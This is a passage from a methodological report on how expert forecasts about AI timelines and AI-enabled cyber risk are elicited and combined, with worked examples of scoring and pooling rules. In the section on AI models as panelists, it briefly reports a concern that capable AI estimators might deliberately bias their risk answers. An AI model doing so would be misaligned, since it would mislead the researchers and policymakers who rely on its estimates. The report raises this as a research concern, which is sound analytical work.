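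Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training might reduce this effect. The experiment also concerned risks to humanity, not AI capabilities, so the huge factor in its results doesn't carry over to a forecast of around 50%. It is more relevant to the lowest capability forecasts. For example, the median ESPAI respondent gave FAOL a 0% chance within 10 years, which could mean one in 300, one in a million, or a refusal to take the idea seriously.

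### Forecasting what a panel will say

A precisely worded question can also produce misleading data if it asks for something unusual. LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the panel's report first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

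In November 2025, critics pointed out that an expected share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a party to win 52% of the vote may be almost certain that it will win the election. The best answer to LEAP's question depends on three quantities:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 20% chance that progress is rapid (p), that 80% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it is (a), and that 15% would choose it if it isn't (b). The expected share of panelists choosing "rapid" is then (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.15) = 28%, which is the best answer if the survey penalizes squared errors, as LEAP did. If it penalized absolute errors, the best answer would be 15%. A respondent who misread the question as asking for the chance of rapid progress would answer 20%.

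Very different beliefs can lead to the same answer, so the calculation can't be reversed to work out what a respondent believes. Someone who gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, but expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" regardless, would also answer about 28%.

At least some respondents misread the question, including one superforecaster who later said he had. The question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages, and even the LEAP team described the question incorrectly in two different ways, once in the main text and once in a footnote.

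The LEAP team chose the unusual wording so that it could score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panelists' votes. After the criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The corrected description still doesn't show which question each respondent had answered.

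Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. One critic argued that setting the minimum this high could distort the answers. A member of the LEAP team replied that respondents choose the closest scenario, so those who expect even slower progress would still choose the slow one. The team member added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. LEAP could have tested the objection by giving a random half of the panel a less ambitious slow scenario.

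In spring 2026, LEAP worded its AGI question more clearly. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. This wording makes clear that the 80% is a probability and not a share of votes, but readers can still mistake which definition of AGI the panelists used. The Forecasting Research Institute told them that AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote to its summary instead refers to beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a higher standard of performance.

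### What randomized wording can repair

When researchers don't assign wordings at random, the cause of a difference between two groups is usually unclear. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compared their survey with LEAP's from February 2026. The median economist gave the rapid scenario 10% in their survey and 20% in LEAP's. The researchers suggest that the difference could come from the samples or from timing, since their survey had begun four months earlier. The general public gave nearly the same answers in both surveys, 19% and 20%, so the way the surveys presented the scenarios seems a less likely cause, though the comparison can't rule it out.

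Random assignment measures the effect of wording but does not identify the right answer. The two HLMI dates from the 2023 ESPAI, 17 and 34 years away, could both be too early or both too late. The combined forecast of 24 years is more accurate than both only if the true date is close to it. Using both wordings keeps the headline result from depending entirely on one arbitrary choice, provided that the survey also publishes the separate results.

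Question wording may distort trends less than it distorts dates. If the fixed-years wording always doubles the estimated time to HLMI, a fall from 20 years to 15 under the other wording will appear as a fall from 40 to 30. Both falls are 25%, so a forecaster should compare percentages rather than years. The ratio between the wordings was fairly stable, at about 2.3 in 2019 and 2.0 in 2023, but two estimates from different methods are weak evidence. If the ratio changed as HLMI came closer, part of any trend would come from the wording.

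With 1,714 answers about HLMI, ESPAI can be split between two question wordings and still have a large group for each. A panel of 12 experts would have only six for each wording, so one unusual person could create or hide a gap. Researchers with a small panel can instead ask each expert the question both ways. Suppose an expert is asked how many years it will take to reach a 50% chance and answers 20, but later puts the probability within 20 years at 30%. The expert can then see the contradiction and decide which number to change, though the revised answer may still be wrong.

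## Structured methods for eliciting expert judgment

Asking an expert the same question in two ways exposes some contradictions, but experts also defer to confident colleagues, misread the task and give ranges that are far too narrow. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for reducing such errors. It sets out what evidence the experts see, when they may talk to each other and how an analyst combines their answers. Most elicitations follow one of four protocols: Delphi, IDEA, SHELF or Cooke's classical model.

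### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. The experts receive the same briefing, and each independently gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, including those of the outliers, and the experts revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle.

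Anonymity should stop people from deferring to the most senior panelist, and written reasons give a lone expert with a good argument a chance to persuade the rest. But people may move toward the group average just because they can see it. Convergence is therefore weak evidence that a panel has become more accurate, and researchers who want to measure agreement should use the first-round answers.

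Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. At the recent pace on METR's chart, AI time horizons would double before the study ended.

The IDEA protocol stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first make private estimates, then see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. Experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments, and they don't have to agree at the end.

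IDEA also changes the question itself. Instead of asking for a 90% range, it asks for four things:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two limits

Experts who start with a best guess tend to set limits too close to it, so the limits come first. The fourth step is needed because people often give much the same range whether they are asked for 60% or 90% confidence. Suppose an expert gives limits of 20% and 45%, a best guess of 30%, and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the analyst can multiply each limit's distance from the best guess by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, which gives 15% to 52.5%. This is only a rule of thumb, and it can produce impossible limits for values near 0% or 100%.

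SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private judgments, but the group must then agree on a single probability distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Discussion can correct a mistake that most of the experts share, such as overlooking a shortage of computer chips, while averaging their judgments would leave it in place. However, a persuasive speaker or a clumsy facilitator can shift the result, and the agreed distribution does not show how much the experts disagreed.

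### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they do on a test. Besides the real questions, the experts answer seed questions from the same field, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, the true answers fall into a well-calibrated expert's bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

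The calibration score compares these expected shares (p) with the observed shares (s):

mismatch = sum over the four bins of s × ln(s ÷ p)

For a well-calibrated expert, the mismatch multiplied by twice the number of seed questions roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed by chance. It ranges from near 0 for a bad match to near 1 for a good one.

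The information score rewards narrow ranges. It compares the expert's percentiles with an even spread over a background range that the analyst chooses, where r is the share of that range in each bin:

information = sum over the four bins of p × ln(p ÷ r)

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off. The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

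Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, each with a background range of 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three percentiles for every question. The true answers are 15, 30, 40, 46, 48, 52, 54, 60, 70 and 85.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 20, 50, 80 | 35, 50, 65 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
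| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | 0.187 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 70% | 30% | 0% |

For expert A, the mismatch is 0.2 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly 83% of the time. Six of the ten true answers fall outside expert C's 90% ranges, even though C sounds by far the most precise. Narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds and information scores usually differ by much less.

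Expert B's weight depends on the small number of seed questions. Ten questions are too few to distinguish moderate overconfidence from bad luck. With 20 questions and the same proportions in each bin, B's calibration score would fall to 0.006, below the cut-off, and A would receive all the weight.

Good seed questions about AI are also hard to find. Experts who follow the field will remember published benchmark scores, so a question about them tests memory. Unpublished results, or results due within a few months, would work better. Even then, someone who predicts next quarter's scores well may be no better than other experts at forecasting AI capabilities in 2040.

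### How much the protocols improve accuracy

The best evidence for these methods comes from outside AI. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments with Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of individual estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five comparisons, less accurate in one and about equal in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured group methods. These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size, and many of the experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions.

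Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found in 2010 that using a four-step question instead of a three-step one reduced experts' overconfidence by about 12 percentage points. They measured overconfidence as the gap between the experts' stated confidence and the share of their ranges that contained the true value.

The evidence for Cooke's weights is more disputed. Early studies compared them with equal weights on the same seed questions used to calculate them, which favored Cooke's method. In 2008 Robert Clemen reanalyzed 14 studies, leaving out one seed question at a time and predicting it with weights calculated from the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Cooke objected that leaving out a question gives more weight to experts who answered it badly, which biases the test against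 his method.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke used larger groups of held-out questions. Weighting the experts improved the results in 26 of 33 studies, and a result that good would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. This is fairly strong evidence that weighting helps on new questions of the same kind. It does not show that weights based on questions with known answers improve forecasts of events decades away, and no study of AI timelines has tested that.

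### IDEA in AI risk models

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has applied IDEA to models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its first attempt was a two-hour online workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invited 20 experts in cybersecurity and AI, and seven answered every question. The experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with help from a language model, starting from a baseline of 25% without AI.

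The experts in the workshop made estimates for a given level of AI ability rather than predicting when AI would reach it. They saw a puzzle from the Cybench benchmark and assumed that it was the hardest one the model could solve. They did this for five puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. Their answers implied a success rate of 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench.

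Murray and colleagues split the experts into two groups that followed the same procedure with the same material, a rare test of whether a panel's result is repeatable. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the two groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points across the five puzzles. By comparison, the experts estimated that the models of the time added only five to ten points to the attackers' chances. The workshop's organizers also had to exclude two experts who had misread the question, so the discussion had not cleared up every misunderstanding. The groups were very small, and larger ones would probably differ less.

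In December 2025, SaferAI expanded the approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), which models an attack using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Experts estimate each parameter at about five levels of AI capability. The paper defines "can solve" more precisely than the OECD's early studies defined "can do". A hypothetical model that can solve a chosen task succeeds at it, and at easier ones, more than 90% of the time, but usually fails at harder ones. Experts also do short calibration exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion.

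Separating capability from timing makes change easier to track. When a new model solves a harder task, the analyst can look up the experts' estimate for that capability level without asking them again. Any rise in the estimated risk then comes from the benchmark result rather than a change in the experts' mood. The estimates can still go out of date, for example if companies improve their defenses.

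Structured elicitation is a lot of work for experts. For one model of ransomware attacks on small companies, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 experts and recruited nine. Each expert had to estimate ten parameters at five capability levels in each of two rounds, with four numbers per estimate, for a total of 400 numbers plus written reasons. One expert gave the same answer at all five levels for one parameter. Another gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that this person had ignored the baseline.

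The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a count has no upper limit. Barrett and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as people might if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts, so the four-step question evidently had not made everyone equally cautious.

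Direct tests of accuracy are scarce. In one, Murray, Barrett and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 baseline probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert challenged all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and baseline figures for attacks without AI are much easier to check than estimates of a hypothetical model's effects.

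A workshop of 22 experts later considered what such risk models still lack. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that validation is among the least developed parts of the field, because the catastrophes being modeled have not happened and records of near misses are poor. They also point out that most models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be correlated, and experts would struggle to estimate all of those correlations.

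The participants favored testing individual parts of a model. Some experiments give novice hackers access to an AI system and measure how much better they do. If experts had estimated the improvement beforehand, researchers could compare those estimates with the results. Such experiments could show whether experts consistently overestimate what a benchmark score means in practice, but they can't validate an estimate of total annual damage.

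### Debate in the XPT

The XPT tested whether a long, structured debate would bring the forecasts of experts and superforecasters closer together. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, later in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organizers offered rewards for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

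After four months of debate in a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on the tournament, neither group had changed the other's views much.

The institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. They spent eight weeks looking for the causes of their disagreement. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptical group's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still 167 times the skeptical group's at the end, down from 250 times at the start.

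These questions concern catastrophe, and people might converge more easily on a benchmark score. Among SaferAI's ransomware experts, the spread of answers fell by about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55 by Lorenz and Fritz's measure. But those experts had started from the same baselines and descriptions of AI capability, whereas the XPT's two groups held very different general views of the future. Discussion can settle what a question means and give people facts they lack, but it seems to do much less when people weigh the same facts differently.

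### Choosing experts by their reasoning

If debate doesn't settle a disagreement, an analyst might read both sides' explanations and give more weight to the better ones. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of an earlier forecasting tournament, suggests that people are poor at this. It examined 5,190 explanations of forecasts about world politics. Other forecasters had rated their usefulness from 1 to 5, using a checklist for good forecasting from the tournament's training.

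The raters agreed weakly, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.24. Kappa gives no credit for near misses on a five-point scale, but it fell to 0.12 when the researchers reduced the scale to "above 3" and "3 or below". Although the raters had been forecasting the same questions, they did not share a clear idea of what makes an explanation good.

Poor agreement between raters only partly explains why their ratings predicted forecast accuracy so poorly. Each explanation had about 11 ratings, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.33, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average rating a reliability of about 0.85. Yet these averages had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, which means the raters' shared preferences were largely unrelated to it. They strongly favored longer explanations, though length was almost unrelated to accuracy, and gave too little weight to extreme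 confidence, which was associated with less accurate forecasts.

A single forecast can succeed or fail by luck, which limits how well any measure can predict its accuracy. But a language model did better on the same explanations. Karvetski and colleagues had the model score each explanation for up to 60 features, such as the use of statistics or signs of overconfidence, and combined the scores into one number, which had a correlation of 0.23 with the forecasts' accuracy.

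Human ratings were more useful for judging forecasters than for judging single forecasts. When the ratings were averaged over at least ten explanations per forecaster, their correlation with accuracy rose to 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the language model's scores. In a second study, raters judged how helpful an explanation was for revising their own forecast. Their ratings did slightly better than the model's scores on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16) but worse on forecasters (0.33 against 0.46).

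Past accuracy is a better guide when it is available. In the same tournament, forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next. Few AI experts have a comparable record, though, so an organizer may have only their explanations to judge them by. Both human and machine ratings were better at identifying weak forecasters than at separating good ones from the best. Such ratings could help exclude the least careful members of a panel, but they are a poor basis for choosing between experts who both argue well.

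### AI models as panelists

Because human panels are slow and expensive, researchers have begun to replace them with language models. In 2026 the best AI forecasters came close to matching top human forecasters on questions about near-term events. But expert panels usually face questions whose answers may never be observable, such as how likely an attack would be to succeed if a model had a certain ability.

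Lorenz and Fritz ran a Delphi process in which language models played five experts with different backgrounds, and another model summarized their arguments. They first tested the panel on questions with known answers, hiding one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asking the panel to predict it from other agents' scores. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average score.

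On one benchmark, the panels made their largest errors when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent they could see. Capability forecasters usually face this situation, because they want to know how well the next model will do.

For questions without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz compared the AI panels with human ones. On SaferAI's malware question, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were an average of five points away from those of one of the two human groups. The human groups were 16.6 points apart, so the panel could not have been close to both. In Barrett and colleagues' ransomware study, simulated experts based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The study's risk model multiplies these estimates together, and the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times higher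 with the human experts' estimates than with the simulated experts'.

One large disagreement came from the wording of a question. The briefing for the ransomware study said that 30% of victims pay a ransom of $550,000. When asked about the size of the ransom, most AI panelists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000 per attack. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Rerunning an AI panel is cheap, so researchers could use one to find ambiguous questions before human experts see them.

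Five AI personas on one model add little independent judgment, so they are not equivalent to a panel of five people. In the first round, different personas on the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart on average, while the same persona on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the panelists saw a summary of each other's views, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4 points. A panel of several different models would be more informative.

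Jackson and colleagues also raise the concern of circularity, because the systems that estimate the risks of AI are built in much the same way as the systems being assessed. More capable estimating systems might deliberately bias their answers. Policymakers may be less willing to act on a machine's estimate than on a human expert's, even if the two are equally accurate.

The evidence is weakest for distant forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz used two AI panels to repeat a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both AI panels estimated about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two AI panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different levels of investment, because those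 are the most useful to governments. No one has yet shown that AI panels answer such questions accurately, and forecasts for the options that governments don't choose can never be compared with an outcome.

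## Combining many answers into one forecast

Readers of a survey usually see a single date or curve instead of the individual answers. AI Impacts produces ESPAI's curves by fitting a probability distribution to each respondent's three answers and averaging the distributions. The fitting has little effect on the results, but a different averaging rule can move some of the published dates by more than a decade.

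### From three answers to a curve

Combining ESPAI answers requires a full probability curve for each respondent, because the survey's two wordings, and its HLMI and FAOL questions, did not all cover the same points in time. "Within 20 years" also ends in a different calendar year in each round. A curve gives a probability for every year, so an analyst can combine everyone's forecasts for any given year, such as 2050.

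AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, one for the curve's shape and one for how far it stretches over time. Two numbers are enough to match two answers, but usually not three. Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. Only one gamma curve passes through the 10% and 50% points, and it reaches 90% after about 35 years. By year 100 it is above 99.99%, so it leaves out almost all of the respondent's 10% chance that the milestone takes more than 100 years.

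Since the curve has to miss something, the analyst needs a loss function, which measures how badly a curve misses the answers. The best fit is the curve with the smallest loss. Earlier analyses of ESPAI used squared error, where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's:

squared-error loss = sum over the three answers of (p − q)²

Adamczewski objects that this formula treats all gaps of the same size alike. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That multiplies the odds by 777, but the squared error is only about 0.01. Turning 45% into 55% has the same squared error and multiplies the odds by just 1.5. He prefers the log loss:

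log loss = −sum over the three answers of [p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

By this measure, the error at 150 years is about 26 times as large as the error from turning 45% into 55%. Adamczewski estimates that squared error gives extremely poor fits in more than 15% of cases. In the worst cases, the curve matches two answers almost exactly and misses the third, which is always the 10% or 90% answer.

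Switching to log loss fixes these individual curves but hardly changes the average. Adamczewski also tried curves flexible enough to pass through all three answers, and the average again changed little. He says he does not fully understand why, though most of the gamma fits were acceptable to begin with. This is probably partly because an error can be very large in odds but small in probability. If 15% of the curves were ten percentage points too high in a given year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high.

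The choice of curve is likely to matter more for dates far beyond the respondents' answers. The published FAOL curve reaches 80% in 2843, more than eight centuries after the survey, although half of the respondents gave answers only for dates within the next 50 years. Readers can also mistake points on a fitted curve for answers. Adamczewski reports that at least a quarter of the individual curves are at 100% by 2103. One commenter on *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about his analysis, concluded that such people did not seem to be experts. But ESPAI didn't ask anyone about 2103. A respondent who gave a 90% chance within 15 years will normally have a curve close to 100% by then, even if they never claimed to be certain.

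### Means, medians and odds

Once every respondent has a curve, the analyst can combine the probabilities for each year in several ways. Grace and colleagues take the arithmetic mean, which adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people. The main alternatives are the median and the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. For n experts, the rule is:

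pooled odds = (odds of expert 1 × odds of expert 2 × … × odds of expert n)^(1/n)

If two experts say 1% and 10%, their odds are 0.0101 and 0.111. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product, 0.0335, which converts back to a probability of 0.0335 ÷ 1.0335, or 3.2%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, this result falls to 1.0%, while the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. If a third expert says 40%, the median is 10%, whether the lowest forecast is 1% or 0.1%.

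| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10% and 40% | 17.0% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 0.1%, 10% and 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 4.0% |

An expert who says 0.1% instead of 1% is making a much stronger claim, and only the geometric mean gives that claim much weight. This helps if the expert knows something the others don't, but one overconfident answer can pull down the whole forecast.

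The rule breaks down when anyone answers 0% or 100%. A single 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero and overrides everyone else's answer. A single 100% has infinite odds and does the same in the other direction. If both occur, the result is undefined. Many ESPAI respondents gave exactly these answers. For nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are also so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 0 or 1.

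An analyst can prevent a 0% forecast from making the geometric mean zero by replacing extreme answers with a cut-off value, but the result then depends largely on the cut-off. For forecasts of 0% and 10%, the geometric mean is 3.2% with a cut-off of 1%, 1.0% with a cut-off of 0.1%, and 0.3% with a cut-off of 0.01%. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean roughly matched ESPAI's arithmetic mean when he treated every forecast below about 10% as 10% and every forecast above about 90% as 90%. He considers this trimming extreme because the survey itself asks for the years in which the chance will be 10% and 90%.

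The median works even when some answers are zero. It also gives the same curve whether the analyst combines probabilities or years. If at least half of the experts put the chance at 50% or more by 2060, then at least half of them reach 50% in 2060 or earlier. Means don't have this property, and averaging years can give absurd results. Among respondents who named years, the median time to a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because some people entered very large numbers.

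Using the median instead of the mean changes the shape of the forecast. For all six milestones that Adamczewski plotted, the median was below the mean in the early years and above it later on. Suppose five experts give a milestone chances of 0%, 0%, 5%, 30% and 90% by 2035. The median is 5%, but one optimist pulls the mean up to 25%. For 2080, the same experts give chances of 10%, 60%, 95%, 100% and 100%. The median is then 95%, but a pessimist pulls the mean down to 73%. The median curve is steeper and looks more confident, even though both curves come from the same answers.

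Karger and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that taking the mean of well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each then finds separate evidence that raises the chance to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the mean of their forecasts is still 80%. AI experts share much of their evidence, so their mean would need a smaller correction, though how much smaller is unknown.

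One advantage of the mean is that the probabilities for a question with several possible outcomes still add up to 100%. This is why Murphy and colleagues report means instead of medians for two of LEAP's questions, one on the pace of AI progress and one on AI's impact on society. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists' median probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress add up to 98.3%. The choice also changes the economists' estimated chance of rapid progress, which is 14% by the mean and 10% by the median.

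### How far the choice moves the 2023 dates

Unlike the published forecast, Adamczewski's preferred forecast combines the HLMI and FAOL answers and uses the median. Since 1,714 people answered about HLMI and only 774 about FAOL, he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. Without resampling, the HLMI answers would have made up 69% of the total.

His report doesn't give dates for the merged answers under the old averaging rule, but the published curves allow a rough estimate. With equal weights, the merged mean is halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves. In 2110, for example, HLMI is at 80% and FAOL at 50%, so the merged mean is 65%. Interpolating between the other published points gives the third row of this table.

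| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged, mean (rough estimate) | About 2036 | 2070s | 2140 or later |
| Merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL dates are from Adamczewski's recalculation, which is why the midpoint is 2110 and not the published 2116.)

Merging the questions accounts for nearly all of the 26-year shift in the 50% date, from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski likewise notes that his method and the published one give very similar 50% dates when applied to the same question. The 20% date moves by 17 years, about five from merging and about 12 from using the median. Merging alone would delay the 80% date by at least 30 years, but using the median more than offsets this, so the final date is seven years earlier than for HLMI alone.

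The new forecast takes 55 years to go from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for the published HLMI curve. Its range is narrower even though Adamczewski added hundreds of answers, most of which gave much later dates. This is mostly because the new forecast uses the median, which leaves out much of the disagreement that widens a mean curve, so it is little evidence of greater certainty among experts.

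Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and says he chose it for convenience. He is moderately confident about merging the questions. His firmest recommendation, to show the range of individual forecasts, does not change any dates. For 2048, the middle half of the individual forecasts runs from 1% to 60%.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

A mean curve can be wide because each expert is unsure, because the experts disagree, or both. Murphy and colleagues applied a formula to LEAP that separates the two by splitting the curve's variance into the average of the experts' own variances and the variance of their means.

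Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 15. The variances of their forecasts are 25 and 225, which average 125. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them is 100. The total variance is 225, with 56% from the experts' own uncertainty and 44% from their disagreement.

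LEAP's overall split between disagreement among experts and each expert's own uncertainty was almost even, but it varied by question. For the share of new-drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2030, disagreement made up 59%. For work hours, disagreement's share rose from 35% in forecasts for 2025 to 47% in forecasts for 2030. The total standard deviation also rose, from 5.7 to 22 percentage points, so the experts were both less sure and more divided about 2030 in absolute terms.

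These shares are calculated from the experts' stated ranges without adjustment, although people often give ranges that are far too narrow. If every LEAP expert's standard deviation should have been twice as large, their variances would be four times as large, and disagreement would make up 21% of the total variance instead of 51%, even with the same central forecasts. The fitted distributions are another source of error because LEAP asked only for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The tails, which have a large effect on variance, therefore depend on the analyst's choice of distribution.

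Karger and colleagues split the variance further in their 2026 study of AI's economic effects. Respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for outcomes such as GDP growth, both overall and on the assumption that AI progress is rapid. They also gave the probability of rapid progress. From these answers the researchers worked out what each person expected if progress was slow or moderate, dropping anyone whose answers implied a negative variance. They could then separate views about AI progress from views about its effects. The results for economists were:

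| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For GDP growth in 2030, about 84% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty and 16% from disagreement between economists, a much smaller share than in LEAP. Much of this difference probably comes from the questions. GDP growth has a long record, which the survey displayed prominently, so economists had a common starting point, whereas AI-discovered drugs have almost no record. The economists also disagreed more about later years for every outcome. For labor force participation, disagreement rose from 12% of the variance in 2030 to 40% in 2050.

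Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that the disagreement was about AI itself. Karger and colleagues concede that two people who imagine different abilities under the label "rapid" would appear to disagree about economics, but they think the effect is small because respondents' written explanations described broadly similar scenarios.

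Economists disagree about AI capabilities despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This gap has little effect on GDP forecasts because most economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. Raising its probability by 13 points therefore adds about 0.13 points to expected growth, compared with a total standard deviation of 1.5 points. If economists expected rapid progress to triple growth, the same disagreement about capabilities would account for a much larger share of the variance. The scenario probabilities themselves are a better measure of how divided experts are about AI progress.

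### When a group has two camps

Even with the total variance, a reader can't tell whether opinions are spread evenly or fall into two groups. The median can be especially misleading when there are two groups. Suppose 51 of 100 experts give a milestone a 95% chance by 2080 and the other 49 give it 5%. The median is 95%. If two of the optimists change their estimates to 5%, the median drops to 5%, although the other 98 estimates stay the same. The mean moves only from 51% to 49%, but none of the experts gave an estimate near that, and the mean would be nearly the same if everyone had said 50%.

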